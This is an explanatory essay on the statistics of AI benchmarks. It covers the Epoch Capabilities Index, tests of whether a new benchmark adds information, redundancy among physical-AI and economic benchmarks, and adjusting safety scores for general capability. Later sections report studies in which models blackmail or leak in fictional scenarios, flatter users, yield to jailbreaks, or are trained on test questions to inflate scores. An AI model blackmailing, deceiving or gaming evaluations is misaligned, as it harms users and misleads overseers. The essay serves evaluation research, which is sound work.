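A scale can be useful even if no single ability lies behind it. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, assumes that each model has one capability level, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. According to Epoch AI, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI, a visual puzzle benchmark with a steep slope, and about 35 on WeirdML, which tests unusual machine-learning tasks and has a shallow slope. The fitting procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and gives a range of plausible values for each model's capability. The index's zero point and units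 are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The method's main advantage is that it can compare models that have never been tested on the same benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) introduced an earlier version with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Fewer than a fifth of the possible scores were available. No single benchmark can show progress over many years, because old models score close to zero on new benchmarks and new models score close to 100% on old ones. Benchmarks of intermediate difficulty make it possible to place old and new models on the same scale.

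The index also predicts models' time horizons, which were not used to build it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On models held back from the fitting, Ho and colleagues' capability estimates explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. Time horizons are measured mostly on software tasks. They have also risen with each generation of models, as the capability estimates have, so part of this agreement reflects the shared trend.

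Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities. Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A buyer who needs a coding assistant should therefore not rely on the overall index alone, and Epoch AI now publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics.

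Small differences at the top of such a scale don't mean much either. When Hardy and colleagues ranked their leaderboard models by the general latent factor instead of the average score, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.86. About 90% of the models in the top 10% stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

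## Testing whether a new benchmark adds information

A latent factor needs at least two benchmarks before it can appear, so counting latent factors can't settle whether a single new benchmark adds anything. Economists have tests for single newcomers. The simplest is the spanning regression, which extends the alpha regression for a new return factor from the market alone to K existing factors:

f_new = α + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + β_K f_K + ε.

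The slopes describe the mix of existing factors that best tracks the new one, and the intercept α is now the new factor's average return beyond what that mix earns. Suppose the new factor earns 0.5% a month and its only nonzero slope is 0.5, on a momentum factor that earns 0.7% a month. The mix earns half of 0.7%, or 0.35%, so α is 0.15%. If α is indistinguishable from zero, most economists treat the new factor as spanned.

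The result depends on which existing factors the economist includes. *Taming the Factor Zoo* (Feng, Giglio and Xiu, 2020) gives the example of seasonality, a factor based on stocks that tend to do well in the same calendar month each year. Compared with three standard factors (the market, company size and value), seasonality's α has a t-statistic of 2.06. Adding momentum, which has a correlation of 0.63 with seasonality, lowers it to −0.87.

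### Testing many return factors at once

An economist with N new factors or portfolios gets N intercepts. The Gibbons-Ross-Shanken test, published in 1989, is a joint test of whether all of them are zero:

GRS = ((T − N − K)/N) × α̂′Σ̂⁻¹α̂ / (1 + f̄′Ω̂⁻¹f̄).

T is the number of months, α̂ is the list of estimated intercepts, and Σ̂ is the covariance matrix of the unexplained returns. f̄ and Ω̂ are the means and covariance matrix of the existing factors. The term α̂′Σ̂⁻¹α̂ measures how much the new factors would improve the best achievable trade-off between return and risk. If the true intercepts are all zero and returns are normally distributed, the statistic follows an F distribution with N and T − N − K degrees of freedom, which gives the p-value. With one new factor, the statistic is the square of the t-statistic on α.

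In *Lucky factors*, Harvey and Liu (2021) object that this test rejects almost every model and can't show which of two rejected models is better. It also fails when there are more portfolios than months, because there are too few data to estimate Σ̂ without further assumptions. They also show that a factor can have a large α without being useful. Berkshire Hathaway's stock, treated as a factor, has an α of 10.6% a year against five standard factors but does not help explain the returns on other stocks. An AI benchmark could likewise differ from every older benchmark but be unrelated to anything else that models do.

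Feng and colleagues wanted to test each new factor against the whole factor zoo. They had 135 factors published by 2011, another 15 published from 2012 to 2016, and 750 stock portfolios. With so many controls, an ordinary regression gives very imprecise estimates, so they used LASSO, a regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. They measured each portfolio's exposure to a factor by the covariance between their returns. Their double-selection method has three steps:

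1. Use LASSO to predict the portfolios' average returns from their exposures to the old factors, and keep the factors with nonzero coefficients.
2. Use LASSO to predict the portfolios' exposures to the new factor from their exposures to the old ones, and keep those factors too.
3. Run an ordinary regression of average returns on exposures to the new factor and to all the factors kept so far. The new factor adds something if its coefficient is significantly different from zero.

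The second step protects against mistakes in the first. LASSO may drop an old factor that has only a small effect on returns, and if the new factor resembles it, the new one gets the credit. Such mistakes are likely because the first selection is unstable. It kept four factors in the main analysis, but when the researchers repeated the random part of the procedure 200 times, LASSO chose only one of the 135 factors (company size) in more than 70% of the runs. The choice of controls greatly changed the results:

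| Controls | New factors significant at the 10% level, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Three standard factors | 9 |
| Factors from the first selection only | 1 |
| Factors from both selections | 5 |
| All 135 older factors, with no selection | 1 |

The five factors that passed double selection include two measures of profitability. Feng and his co-authors also tested each factor published since 1994 against the ones that came before it, and 17 of 125 passed. If all 125 had been redundant, we would expect about six to pass by chance at the 5% level.

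Harvey and Liu address the luck involved in choosing the best of many candidates. Their bootstrap works as follows:

1. Regress each candidate on the factors already accepted, and subtract the intercept from its returns. The altered candidate rises and falls exactly as before but adds nothing to the explanation of average returns.
2. Draw months at random with replacement. Measure how much each altered candidate reduces the unexplained average returns of individual stocks, and record the largest reduction.
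3. Repeat this many times. Accept the best real candidate if its reduction is larger than 95% of the recorded ones, then look for the next.

They tried 14 candidate factors. When every stock counted equally, the market factor reduced the typical unexplained return by 20.6%, well above the 14.7% that chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time. The company size and value factors passed next, with further reductions of 6.2% and 4.0%, and no other candidate passed. When larger companies counted for more, only the market factor and a factor for company quality passed. Expanding the list to 56 candidates changed neither result.

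### What changes with benchmark scores

In a score matrix, the regression has one row per model instead of one per month:

y = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_K x_K + e,

where y is the new benchmark's score and the x's are the existing ones. The intercept loses its financial meaning because a benchmark's average is arbitrary. If a team removes its easiest questions, every model's score falls and the intercept changes, but the benchmark may rank the models exactly as before. Any new information must be in the remainder e, the difference between a model's score and what its older scores predict. For the benchmark to be worth adding, the remainder should be repeatable, and it should predict something else of interest.

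The first quantity to estimate is R², the share of the new score's variance that the existing benchmarks explain. An ordinary regression overstates R² because even random predictors fit some of the variance by chance. With 51 models, 11 columns of random numbers would explain 22% of the variance on average. Researchers can avoid this by fitting the regression without one model, predicting that model's score, and repeating this for every model. If several models share a developer or a base model, it is safer to leave them all out together.

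Reliability is the share of a score's variance that would recur if researchers repeated the measurement. Suppose existing benchmarks explain 80% of the variance in a new score whose reliability is 0.85. Noise accounts for 15% of the variance, and the existing scores can't predict noise that is independent of them. That leaves at most 5% that is both new and repeatable. If the reliability were only 0.80, nothing new would be left, because the unexplained 20% would all be noise.

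The 5% would also be hard to use. It makes up only a quarter of the unexplained variance, so a ranking of models by their remainders would mostly reflect noise. To raise the remainder's reliability from 0.25 to 0.80, the team would need a test about 12 times as long, assuming the noise comes from the choice of questions.

The 5% is an upper limit partly because the older benchmarks are noisy too. If two benchmarks measured exactly the same ability, each with a reliability of 0.85 and independent errors, their correlation would be 0.85, so one would explain 72% of the other's variance. Subtracting that from the reliability of 85% would leave 13% that seemed new and repeatable, although nothing was new. Spearman's correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which here gives 0.85/0.85, or 1.

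### Estimating reliability and usefulness

The easiest way to estimate reliability is to split the questions into two random halves, score every model on both and correlate the two sets of scores. Questions about the same passage should stay in the same half, or the passage's peculiarities will inflate the estimate. The correlation r is the reliability of a test half as long, so the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), is used to estimate the reliability of the full test. A correlation of 0.74 between the halves gives a reliability of 0.85.

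Splitting a single run misses any noise that affects both halves, such as a prompt format that happens to suit one model. To measure this noise, researchers need to rerun the whole benchmark with reworded prompts and new random seeds. Reliability is also higher when the tested models differ widely in ability than when they are closely matched, so researchers should calculate R² and reliability on the same set of models.

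An outsider who has only the published scores can still make a rough estimate with a formula by Kuder and Richardson:

reliability = (n/(n − 1)) × (1 − m(1 − m)/(n s²)),

where n is the number of questions, m the average share answered correctly and s the standard deviation of that share across models. The formula treats all questions as equally difficult, which usually makes the estimate slightly too low. It covers only the noise from the choice of questions.

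To test whether the remainder predicts anything, researchers need an outcome from outside the matrix. Suppose a team has built a coding benchmark and knows how often programmers accept each model's code. Under the double-selection method, the team would keep as controls the older benchmarks that predict either acceptance or the new benchmark's scores. It would then check whether adding the new score improves predictions of acceptance for models left out of the fitting. If the team had only 30 models, LASSO would have far less data than it had with 750 portfolios, so the team would do better to choose a few controls in advance.

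A team that picks the best of several new benchmarks should also correct for that selection, as Harvey and Liu do. It could shuffle the benchmarks' remainders among the models many times, recording the largest improvement from any benchmark each time.

### Twelve benchmarks for physical AI

*A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* applies this kind of regression to 12 benchmarks of how well models understand physical space. Its matrix covers 51 models, with 405 scores from published sources and 159 from the researchers' own runs. They predicted each benchmark from the other 11 with ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients to reduce overfitting, and left out one model at a time. The median benchmark had about 47% of its variance predicted by the others. These are the three most predictable benchmarks and the three least predictable, with reliabilities calculated from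 the Kuder–Richardson formula:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions | Variance predicted | Rough reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where2Place | Pointing to free space | 100 | 73% | 0.95 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | Pointing to a described place | 200 | 72% | 0.97 |
| ERQA | Reasoning and planning for robots | 400 | 71% | 0.92 |
| BLINK | Visual perception across several images | 3,807 | 38% | 1.00 |
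| RoboSpatial | Space from a robot's viewpoint | 350 | 35% | 0.92 |
| RealWorldQA | Questions about real-world scenes | 765 | 32% | 0.97 |

The researchers attribute the low figures for the last three to information the other benchmarks lack, but acknowledge that noise could also be the cause. Based on the reliabilities, the choice of questions accounts for only about 3% of the variance in RealWorldQA, while 68% is unexplained. Differences in how laboratories ran the tests could account for much more, since most of the scores came from model developers and benchmark papers. For 25 scores, published values conflicted and the researchers used the median. Repeated runs under the same conditions would show how much of the 68% is noise.

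Two pairs of benchmarks were close substitutes. The rank correlation was 0.88 between EmbSpatial and CV-Bench, which both test spatial relations in single images, and 0.86 between the two pointing benchmarks. When the researchers replaced each pair with its average, 22 of the 51 models moved at least three places in the overall ranking. MiMo-Embodied-7B fell nine places and GPT-4o rose nine. Some models' original ranks therefore depended on how often the suite tested the same skill.

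Much of the overlap among the other benchmarks came from general capability. After the researchers removed the part of each score that nine general benchmarks could explain, the average correlation strength fell from 0.49 to 0.25. The correlations within the two substitute pairs stayed close to 0.8, so the two benchmarks in each pair appear to measure the same specific skill.

### Economic benchmarks and two opposite verdicts

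Zhu tested whether benchmarks of economically useful work measure anything distinct from the rest of a leaderboard. The data come from a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which listed 548 model configurations. A configuration is a model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Zhu kept the 421 configurations with enough scores, but the main tests use only the 96 with all twelve scores.

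Four of the twelve benchmarks are economic. GDPval compares models' work on professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 sets tasks for a computer's command line, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test whether an agent can use tools to complete a customer's request. Zhu set four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis, one of them in two parts:

| Hypothesis | Result | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
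| The first latent factor carries more than half of the shared variance | 74.5% | Yes |
| Release date explains at least 30% of the variance in that latent factor | 50.5% | Yes |
| Adjusting for release date lowers its share by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | No |
| The economic benchmarks form a latent factor of their own | Only one latent factor retained | No |
| Several latent factors predict economic scores better than a single index | Error lower by 0.037 | Yes |

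Zhu adjusted for release date by regressing each benchmark on it and repeating the analysis on the residuals. The first latent factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This 14.9-point fall just misses the 15-point threshold, but the miss means little because the 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points. With one row per base model instead of one per configuration, the fall was 24.1 points. Zhu acknowledges that the threshold came from a misreading of Kearns's results. The adjustment removes real progress along with any other effect of time, so it shows how much the benchmarks still have in common once release date is accounted for.

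The economic benchmarks did not form their own latent factor under parallel analysis, which keeps only factors larger than those found in random data. As in the invented example of mathematics and coding, one dominant dimension left little room for a second. Before the date adjustment, the largest eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a total of 12, which left 2.47 for all the others. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, and it would have needed 64% of that remainder to pass its threshold of 1.57. After the adjustment, parallel analysis again kept only one factor.

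Zhu extracted three latent factors anyway, as an exploratory step. All four economic benchmarks had their highest loadings on the same factor, but even that factor is not specifically economic. A test of broad knowledge (0.69) and a harder set of command-line tasks that Zhu had classified as scientific coding (0.82) also had their highest loadings on it, and both loadings were higher than those of τ³-Banking (0.54) and τ²-Bench (0.50).

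For the predictive test, Zhu held out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. One version summarised the eleven as a single average, and the other as three latent factors. To prevent data leakage, Zhu re-estimated the factors each time without the models whose scores were being predicted.

With ridge regression, the average explained 77% of the variance in economic scores and the three latent factors explained 81%. Using the factors instead of the average reduced mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), where a benchmark's total variance is 1. Predictions improved for three of the four benchmarks individually, but the interval for the fourth, τ²-Bench, included zero. Removing near-duplicate configurations barely changed the overall difference (0.038).

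The result reversed for learners based on decision trees, which predict by sorting models into groups and averaging the scores in each. With these, the single average did better, by 0.23 with random forests and 0.18 with gradient boosting. Zhu's plan did not specify a learner, and the main result uses ridge regression because it made the smallest errors, which is a reasonable choice. The tree methods predicted economic scores less accurately even from the single average and got worse with three inputs, which suggests that 96 configurations were too few for them. Still, the advantage of several latent factors is small and depends on the method, so it needs confirmation on another leaderboard.

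Both results can be true because a dimension can be too small for parallel analysis to detect and still improve predictions. Suppose a second dimension accounted for 4% of the variance in each of the twelve benchmarks. Its contributions would total 0.48, far below the parallel analysis threshold of 1.57. But knowing a model's position on that dimension could reduce the error in predicting each benchmark by up to 0.04, about as much as Zhu found.

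Neither verdict establishes that the economic benchmarks add information. A benchmark has less to add when the other benchmarks predict its scores well. With 81% of the variance explained, a reliability of 0.85 would leave only about 4% that is both new and repeatable, but Zhu does not report the reliabilities. Zhu also included the other three economic benchmarks among the predictors for each one, and did not run the sharper test of withholding all four at once. The gain from using several latent factors was not specific to economic work, since it averaged 0.048 on the other eight benchmarks, slightly more than on the economic ones.

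Zhu recommends that developers of new benchmarks run both tests. In this scheme, a benchmark that passes both adds a construct, one that passes only the predictive test shares some finer structure with existing benchmarks, and one that fails both is measuring general progress again. The last conclusion is too strong for a benchmark unlike all the others, which could measure something real and still fail both tests because the existing benchmarks would not predict it well. Zhu accepts that such a benchmark needs evidence from an outside outcome. Its developers should also report its reliability, since pure noise would fail both tests.

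### When redundancy is useful

Averaging two benchmarks of the same ability gives a more precise measure than either benchmark alone. If each has a reliability of 0.85 and their errors are independent, their average has a reliability of 0.92. A leaderboard can therefore keep both, provided it combines them into one column.

Redundancy also reduces the testing needed, because a short benchmark can replace a long one that ranks models the same way. The physical-AI researchers looked for a small set that could replace all twelve of their benchmarks. They added one benchmark at a time, rating each candidate by multiplying the spread of the models' scores on it by the share of its variance that the benchmarks already chosen could not explain. Four benchmarks captured 78.5% of the total for all twelve.

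The choice of those four depends on an arbitrary decision to count right answers rather than wrong ones. The researchers measured spread with the Gini coefficient, which divides the typical gap between models by the average score and therefore favours difficult benchmarks. RefSpatial-Bench, which they chose first, had an average of 30% and a Gini coefficient of 0.34. CV-Bench, which they chose last, had an average of 82% and a coefficient of 0.04. If they had counted wrong answers, the gaps between models would have been the same, but the coefficients would have been about 0.15 and 0.17, and RefSpatial-Bench would have ranked below CV-Bench on this measure. The selection rule also favours noisy benchmarks, because it treats all unexplained variance as information.

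*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) proposes a way to check benchmarks for redundancy without testing many models. It uses sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into thousands of features, and records which features each question activates. If two benchmarks activate largely the same features, they probably test similar things. For example, one mathematics benchmark asks what percentage of a person's spools of thread are blue, and another asks what percentage of a person's socks are red. This could be a first check that takes little compute, but it can't replace scores from a large set of models, because two benchmarks can activate the same features and still rank models differently if one is much harder.

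A near-duplicate benchmark can also reveal that a developer has trained a model to do well on a particular test. Because EmbSpatial and CV-Bench are closely related, a model's EmbSpatial score should usually predict its CV-Bench score to within about 3 points. A model that scored 9 points higher on CV-Bench than predicted would be worth checking for such training.

A model may beat the score predicted from its other benchmark results because it has learned the test questions, or because the benchmark measures something the others don't measure directly. In Zhu's data, a version of Grok 4.3 with reasoning turned off beat its predicted GDPval score by more than one standard deviation, and Zhu suggests that GDPval rewards a way of working that the other benchmarks capture only indirectly. Investigators can distinguish the two explanations by writing new questions of the same kind, because a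 model that had only learned the old questions would lose its advantage on the new ones.

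## Removing general capability from safety scores

A model can do better on a safety benchmark because it understands the questions better, without any change in how it tends to behave. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, proposed a test for this and named their paper after the practice of presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. The test has three steps:

1. Collect many models' scores on a set of capability benchmarks and standardise them.
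2. Find the first principal component, and use each model's weighted sum as its capability score.
3. Reverse safety scores where necessary so that higher always means safer, then calculate the rank correlation between each safety benchmark and the capability score.

They used 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and 26 chat models. The first component captured 71% of the variance. These are their main results, with the calibration figures showing correlations with accuracy instead of the capability score:

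| What the benchmarks test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Whether people or AI judges prefer the replies | MT-Bench 0.79, Chatbot Arena 0.62 |
| Knowledge of everyday morality | ETHICS 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA (multiple choice) 0.81 |
| Hard questions for research on supervising stronger AI | QuALITY 0.89, GPQA 0.78 |
| Coping with misleading or altered text | ANLI 0.82, AdvGLUE 0.66, AdvGLUE++ 0.46 |
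| Social bias | Discrim-Eval 0.33, CrowS-Pairs 0.29, BBQ (ambiguous questions) −0.37 |
| Calibration, or knowing how likely an answer is to be right | Brier score 0.96, RMS calibration error 0.20 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training) | Three attacks, −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Ethical behaviour in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy −0.67 |
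| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP, three subjects, −0.81 to −0.88 |

Around half of the benchmarks they examined correlated highly with capability. They counted correlations below 0.40 as low and, for comparison, gave the average correlation between two capability benchmarks, 0.68. That comparison is slightly misleading, because a score usually correlates more strongly with a composite than with any one of its parts. The 12 capability benchmarks correlated with the capability score at 0.62 to 0.90, although each was also part of that score.

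A benchmark's research area did not reliably predict its correlation with general capability. BBQ's ambiguous questions, where the passage doesn't settle the answer, had a correlation of −0.37, while its disambiguated questions, which test ordinary reading comprehension, had a correlation of 0.77. AdvGLUE adds typos and misleading rewording to GLUE, an older language benchmark, to test robustness. But the GLUE questions already had a correlation of 0.62, and the changes did not make the test any more distinct from capability.

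Calibration shows how the choice of metric can produce such a difference. For yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 or 0). It equals a calibration error plus the average of p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that are right at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model's stated confidence is always 90% and it is right 90% of the time, while another's is always 60% and it is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 (lower is better). The Brier score therefore improves with accuracy, whereas the RMS calibration error uses only the first term. Wang and colleagues found a similar difference on R-Judge, where balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, but the share of harmless records that models correctly identified had a correlation of only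 0.16.

The sign of a benchmark's correlation with general capability matters for safetywashing but not for redundancy. Ren and colleagues consider WMDP safe from misuse because its scores get worse as models become more capable, so nobody could pass off a capability gain as safety progress. But WMDP's correlation of −0.88 with capability makes a model's rank exactly as predictable as a correlation of +0.88 would. WMDP is useful for checking whether a training method has removed dangerous knowledge from a model, but it adds little to a score matrix of ordinary models.

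All these results come from open models from 2023 and early 2024, which are far weaker than today's. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network), and this wide range raises correlations. Eight of the 26 models were versions of Qwen1.5.

### Partial correlation

Two safety scores may also correlate with each other only because both rise with capability. Partial correlation removes the part that capability explains. If x and y are the safety scores and c is the capability score,

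r_xy·c = (r_xy − r_xc r_yc) / √((1 − r_xc²)(1 − r_yc²)).

Suppose that willingness to accept correction and resistance to flattery each correlate at 0.72 with capability and at 0.54 with each other. The 0.72 is realistic, since *Pressure Reveals Character* reports the same correlation between its general alignment score and the Epoch Capabilities Index. If capability were the only link between the two dispositions, their correlation would be 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.518, which is only 0.022 below the actual figure. Capability leaves 48.2% of the variance in each score unexplained, so the partial correlation controlling for capability is 0.022/0.482, or about 0.045. Capability therefore accounts for nearly all of the original correlation. If the two dispositions had instead correlated at 0.80, the partial correlation would be 0.58, and they would have a lot in common besides capability.

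Regressing both scores on capability and correlating the residuals gives the same answer. Wang and colleagues first replaced all three sets of scores with ranks, then regressed the two of interest on the capability ranks and took the rank correlation of the residuals.

Each control variable reduces precision about as much as removing one model, so with one control the standard deviation in Fisher's approximation becomes 1/√(n − 4). With 24 independent models, the 95% interval for a partial correlation of 0.045 runs from −0.37 to 0.45. The adjustment would explain why the two scores correlated, but it would not show that the dispositions are unrelated.

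### Removing model size

A capability score built from benchmarks may largely reflect how big the models are. Kearns investigated this using 4,395 open models and 19 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Larger models do better on nearly every task, which raises the correlations between all the tasks. The simplest way to reproduce that pattern is with one latent factor that has high loadings on most tasks, so the factor tracks size even though the analysis doesn't include the models' sizes. In Kearns's data, the largest latent factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and size explained 47% of the variance in models' scores on that factor.

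To remove the effect of size, Kearns fitted a scaling law to each task, a curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters, n:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(log n − β))).

Here c is the score expected from guessing, β is the value of log n at which a model is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and α sets how steeply scores rise around that point. Kearns subtracted the predicted scores from the actual ones and correlated the remainders. The average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

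Fitting a curve can remove the effect of capability more fully than the straight line in an ordinary partial correlation. If two scores both follow S-shaped curves as capability rises, subtracting straight lines leaves a similar wave in both sets of residuals, which will then correlate even if the scores have only capability in common.

A safety researcher who controls only for model size would adjust too little for general capability, because models of the same size can differ greatly in their training. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in individual tasks, and much of the 0.48 correlation that remained after controlling for size could still come from general capability.

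Kearns also built size into the latent factor model itself. In this "structured capabilities model", a model's level on each latent factor depends on its size and on a part of its own:

f = w log n + e, and x′ = Λf + u,

where x′ is the list of task scores after a transformation that straightens the S-shaped curves, Λ contains the loadings, and u is specific to each task. Adding size made the model reproduce the correlations slightly less well, raising the RMSEA from 0.062 to 0.068. But it improved the AIC, an index that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). Knowing the models' sizes therefore helped to account for their scores by much more than the few extra parameters cost.

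The single dominant factor also disappeared. The structured model had three main latent factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns takes this as evidence that a general factor like the one Ilić and Gignac found is mostly a proxy for size. But the version without size, fitted to the same transformed scores, gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the transformation broke up the dominant factor, not the inclusion of size. Size also explained 38%, 55% and 42% of the variance in the three new factors, about as much as it explained in the old one.

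Kearns also compared the structured model with a method by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues that uses principal components as capability scores. Kearns left out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated capabilities from the other 18, then fitted the missing task on the models in the bottom 80% of its scores and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. Both methods clearly beat size alone. The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. The sample also contains many variants of the same models, which Ilić and Gignac removed from theirs.

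### Capability or history?

Newer models are usually more capable, and their developers have also had more time to work on safety, so capability and safety could be correlated only because both tend to improve over time. A reader called shash42 raised this objection in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), the team's LessWrong summary of their paper. If developers started removing weapons knowledge from their best models, WMDP's correlation with capability would turn positive, even though the benchmark hadn't changed. A researcher who wanted a low correlation could also get one by choosing models with unusual safety training.

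Changes in training practices alter model behaviour over time. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) found a correlation of −0.68 between release date and a trait it labels "responsible", which measures whether a model writes as if working with the reader, using words such as "we" and "please". Newer models were also more planful (0.42) and less talkative (−0.36). The study suggests that training for agent tasks caused the decline in conversational habits because it rewards terse execution. Anything else that rose over the same period, including capability, could correlate with these traits without causing them.

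Replying to shash42, adamk agreed that the correlations are not evidence of a causal or intrinsic connection, and recommended calculating them among models trained in similar ways. The paper's base models allow such a check because they were trained mainly to predict text, so safety training can explain little of the variation among them. The correlations among these models were still 0.70 for TruthfulQA and ETHICS, 0.91 for QuALITY and −0.66 for sycophancy, so improvements in safety training over time are unlikely to be the main cause of these four. That explanation is harder to rule out for the ambiguous BBQ questions, where the correlation was 0.31 among base models and −0.37 among chat models.

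Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between capability and safety can vary with the sample of models. They tested whether models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Among the original 21 models, more capable ones behaved worse (−0.44), but among 19 added later there was almost no relation (0.07). The correlations in the original and combined samples did not differ significantly, so chance could explain the change. Among models from the same developer, the correlation averaged only −0.14. After adjustment for capability, differences between developers accounted for about a third of the variation in safety ranks on this test and more than half on a jailbreak test. Developers' training choices are a plausible reason.

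An assessor can also control for release date, as Zhu did with economic benchmarks. But if newer models tend to be more capable, few models will be new and weak or old and strong, and an assessor needs such models to separate the effect of capability from that of release date.

### When capability makes models safer

Capability may also cause safer behaviour. A model that is better at chemistry may recognise and refuse more of the dangerous requests it receives. Adjusting for capability would remove this benefit from the model's score, even though its users are safer.

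Whether that is a mistake depends on the question. Someone choosing a model to deploy needs to know how often it will refuse, whatever the reason. A team claiming to have found a new property needs to show that something remains after adjusting for capability. Ren and colleagues mainly ask where safety researchers should spend their effort. They argue that problems which shrink as models improve will get solved anyway, so researchers should work on the others. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it can't establish that a model is safe, because a safety score can have a correlation of 0.9 with capability even if the best model still fails half the time.

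Greater capability can also make the same behaviour more dangerous. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 may be less safe than GPT-2 because it could help design weapons, which GPT-2 could not do. A safety score adjusted for capability would not reflect this, since it compares each model with what is normal at its level of capability.

Some links between capability and safety scores are scoring errors. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions. The model then often answered harmful requests with a single letter, which could hardly help anyone do harm, but Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, still labelled many of these answers unsafe. AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, has the opposite problem because an agent that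 tries and fails counts as safe. In Wang and colleagues' sample of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score, 0.89, and one of the lowest scores on difficult science questions. It may have refused the harmful tasks or failed at them. Adjusting for capability could reduce such errors, but separating refusals from failures would be better.

The adjustment can even create a correlation between uncorrelated dispositions. Suppose persistence and reluctance to answer unclear questions are uncorrelated, but persistence has a correlation of 0.6 with the capability score and reluctance has one of −0.6. The partial correlation is 0.36/0.64, or 0.56. If capability influences both dispositions, the adjustment has revealed a relation that the raw scores hid. But if persistence raises benchmark scores and reluctance lowers them, the relation is an artefact. Among models with equal scores,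 the more reluctant ones will tend to be more persistent, because something must have offset the effect of their reluctance on the score. The correlations alone can't show which explanation is right. Researchers could find out by training one model to be more reluctant and checking whether its capability score falls.

### When the capability measure is too narrow

Controlling for a capability score that misses important abilities removes too little of capability's effect. The two dispositions discussed earlier each have a correlation of 0.72 with capability and 0.54 with each other. If a researcher replaces the full capability score with a quiz that has a correlation of 0.7 with it and is otherwise unrelated to the dispositions, each disposition has a correlation of 0.72 × 0.7, or 0.504, with the quiz. The partial correlation between the dispositions is then (0.54 − 0.254)/(1 − 0.254), or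 0.38, compared with 0.045 for the full score. The researcher might conclude that the dispositions share something besides capability, when controlling for the quiz has just left much of capability's effect in place.

Wang and colleagues adjusted for general capability using the average of MMLU and GPQA, which test knowledge and scientific reasoning but not planning or tool use. This average correlated at 0.60 with success on τ²-Bench's customer-service tasks. After adjustment, no safety score correlated significantly with task success, and the strongest partial correlation was −0.23. However, the study included so few models that it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its size was at least 0.62. The correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test remained after adjustment, but the MMLU and GPQA average correlated at only 0.08 with the jailbreak scores, so it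 could explain very little of that relation. A measure of agentic ability might explain more.

The choice of capability measure can also affect the headline result. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports that general capability is "largely decoupled" from safety, with a correlation of about 0.10. It measured capability by ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where people vote for the reply they prefer. Ren and colleagues classified this leaderboard as an alignment benchmark and found that it had a correlation of 0.62 with their capability score. A broader measure of capability might have a different correlation with safety.

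### When a low correlation is only noise

Noise lowers correlations, so an unreliable benchmark can look distinct from capability. If a safety score has a reliability of 0.25 and its true correlation with a perfectly measured capability is 0.8, the observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √0.25, or 0.4, which is the upper limit of what Ren and colleagues call low. They accept that a low correlation doesn't show a benchmark is good.

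Benchmarks on which all models score similarly are especially at risk, because small random errors can change the models' ranking. MACHIAVELLI's scores varied little across the chat models. In the LessWrong discussion, the reader nostalgebraist suggested reporting the variance across models alongside the correlation, which would make such cases easy to spot.

The small number of models also makes it hard to be confident that a correlation is low. For Discrim-Eval's 0.33, the 95% interval would run from about −0.06 to 0.64 if the 26 models were independent. They came from only eight developers, so the real interval is probably wider. Small samples can also make a correlation look high. In Wang and colleagues' first nine models, the share of harmless records recognised had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, but with 20 models the correlation was 0.16.

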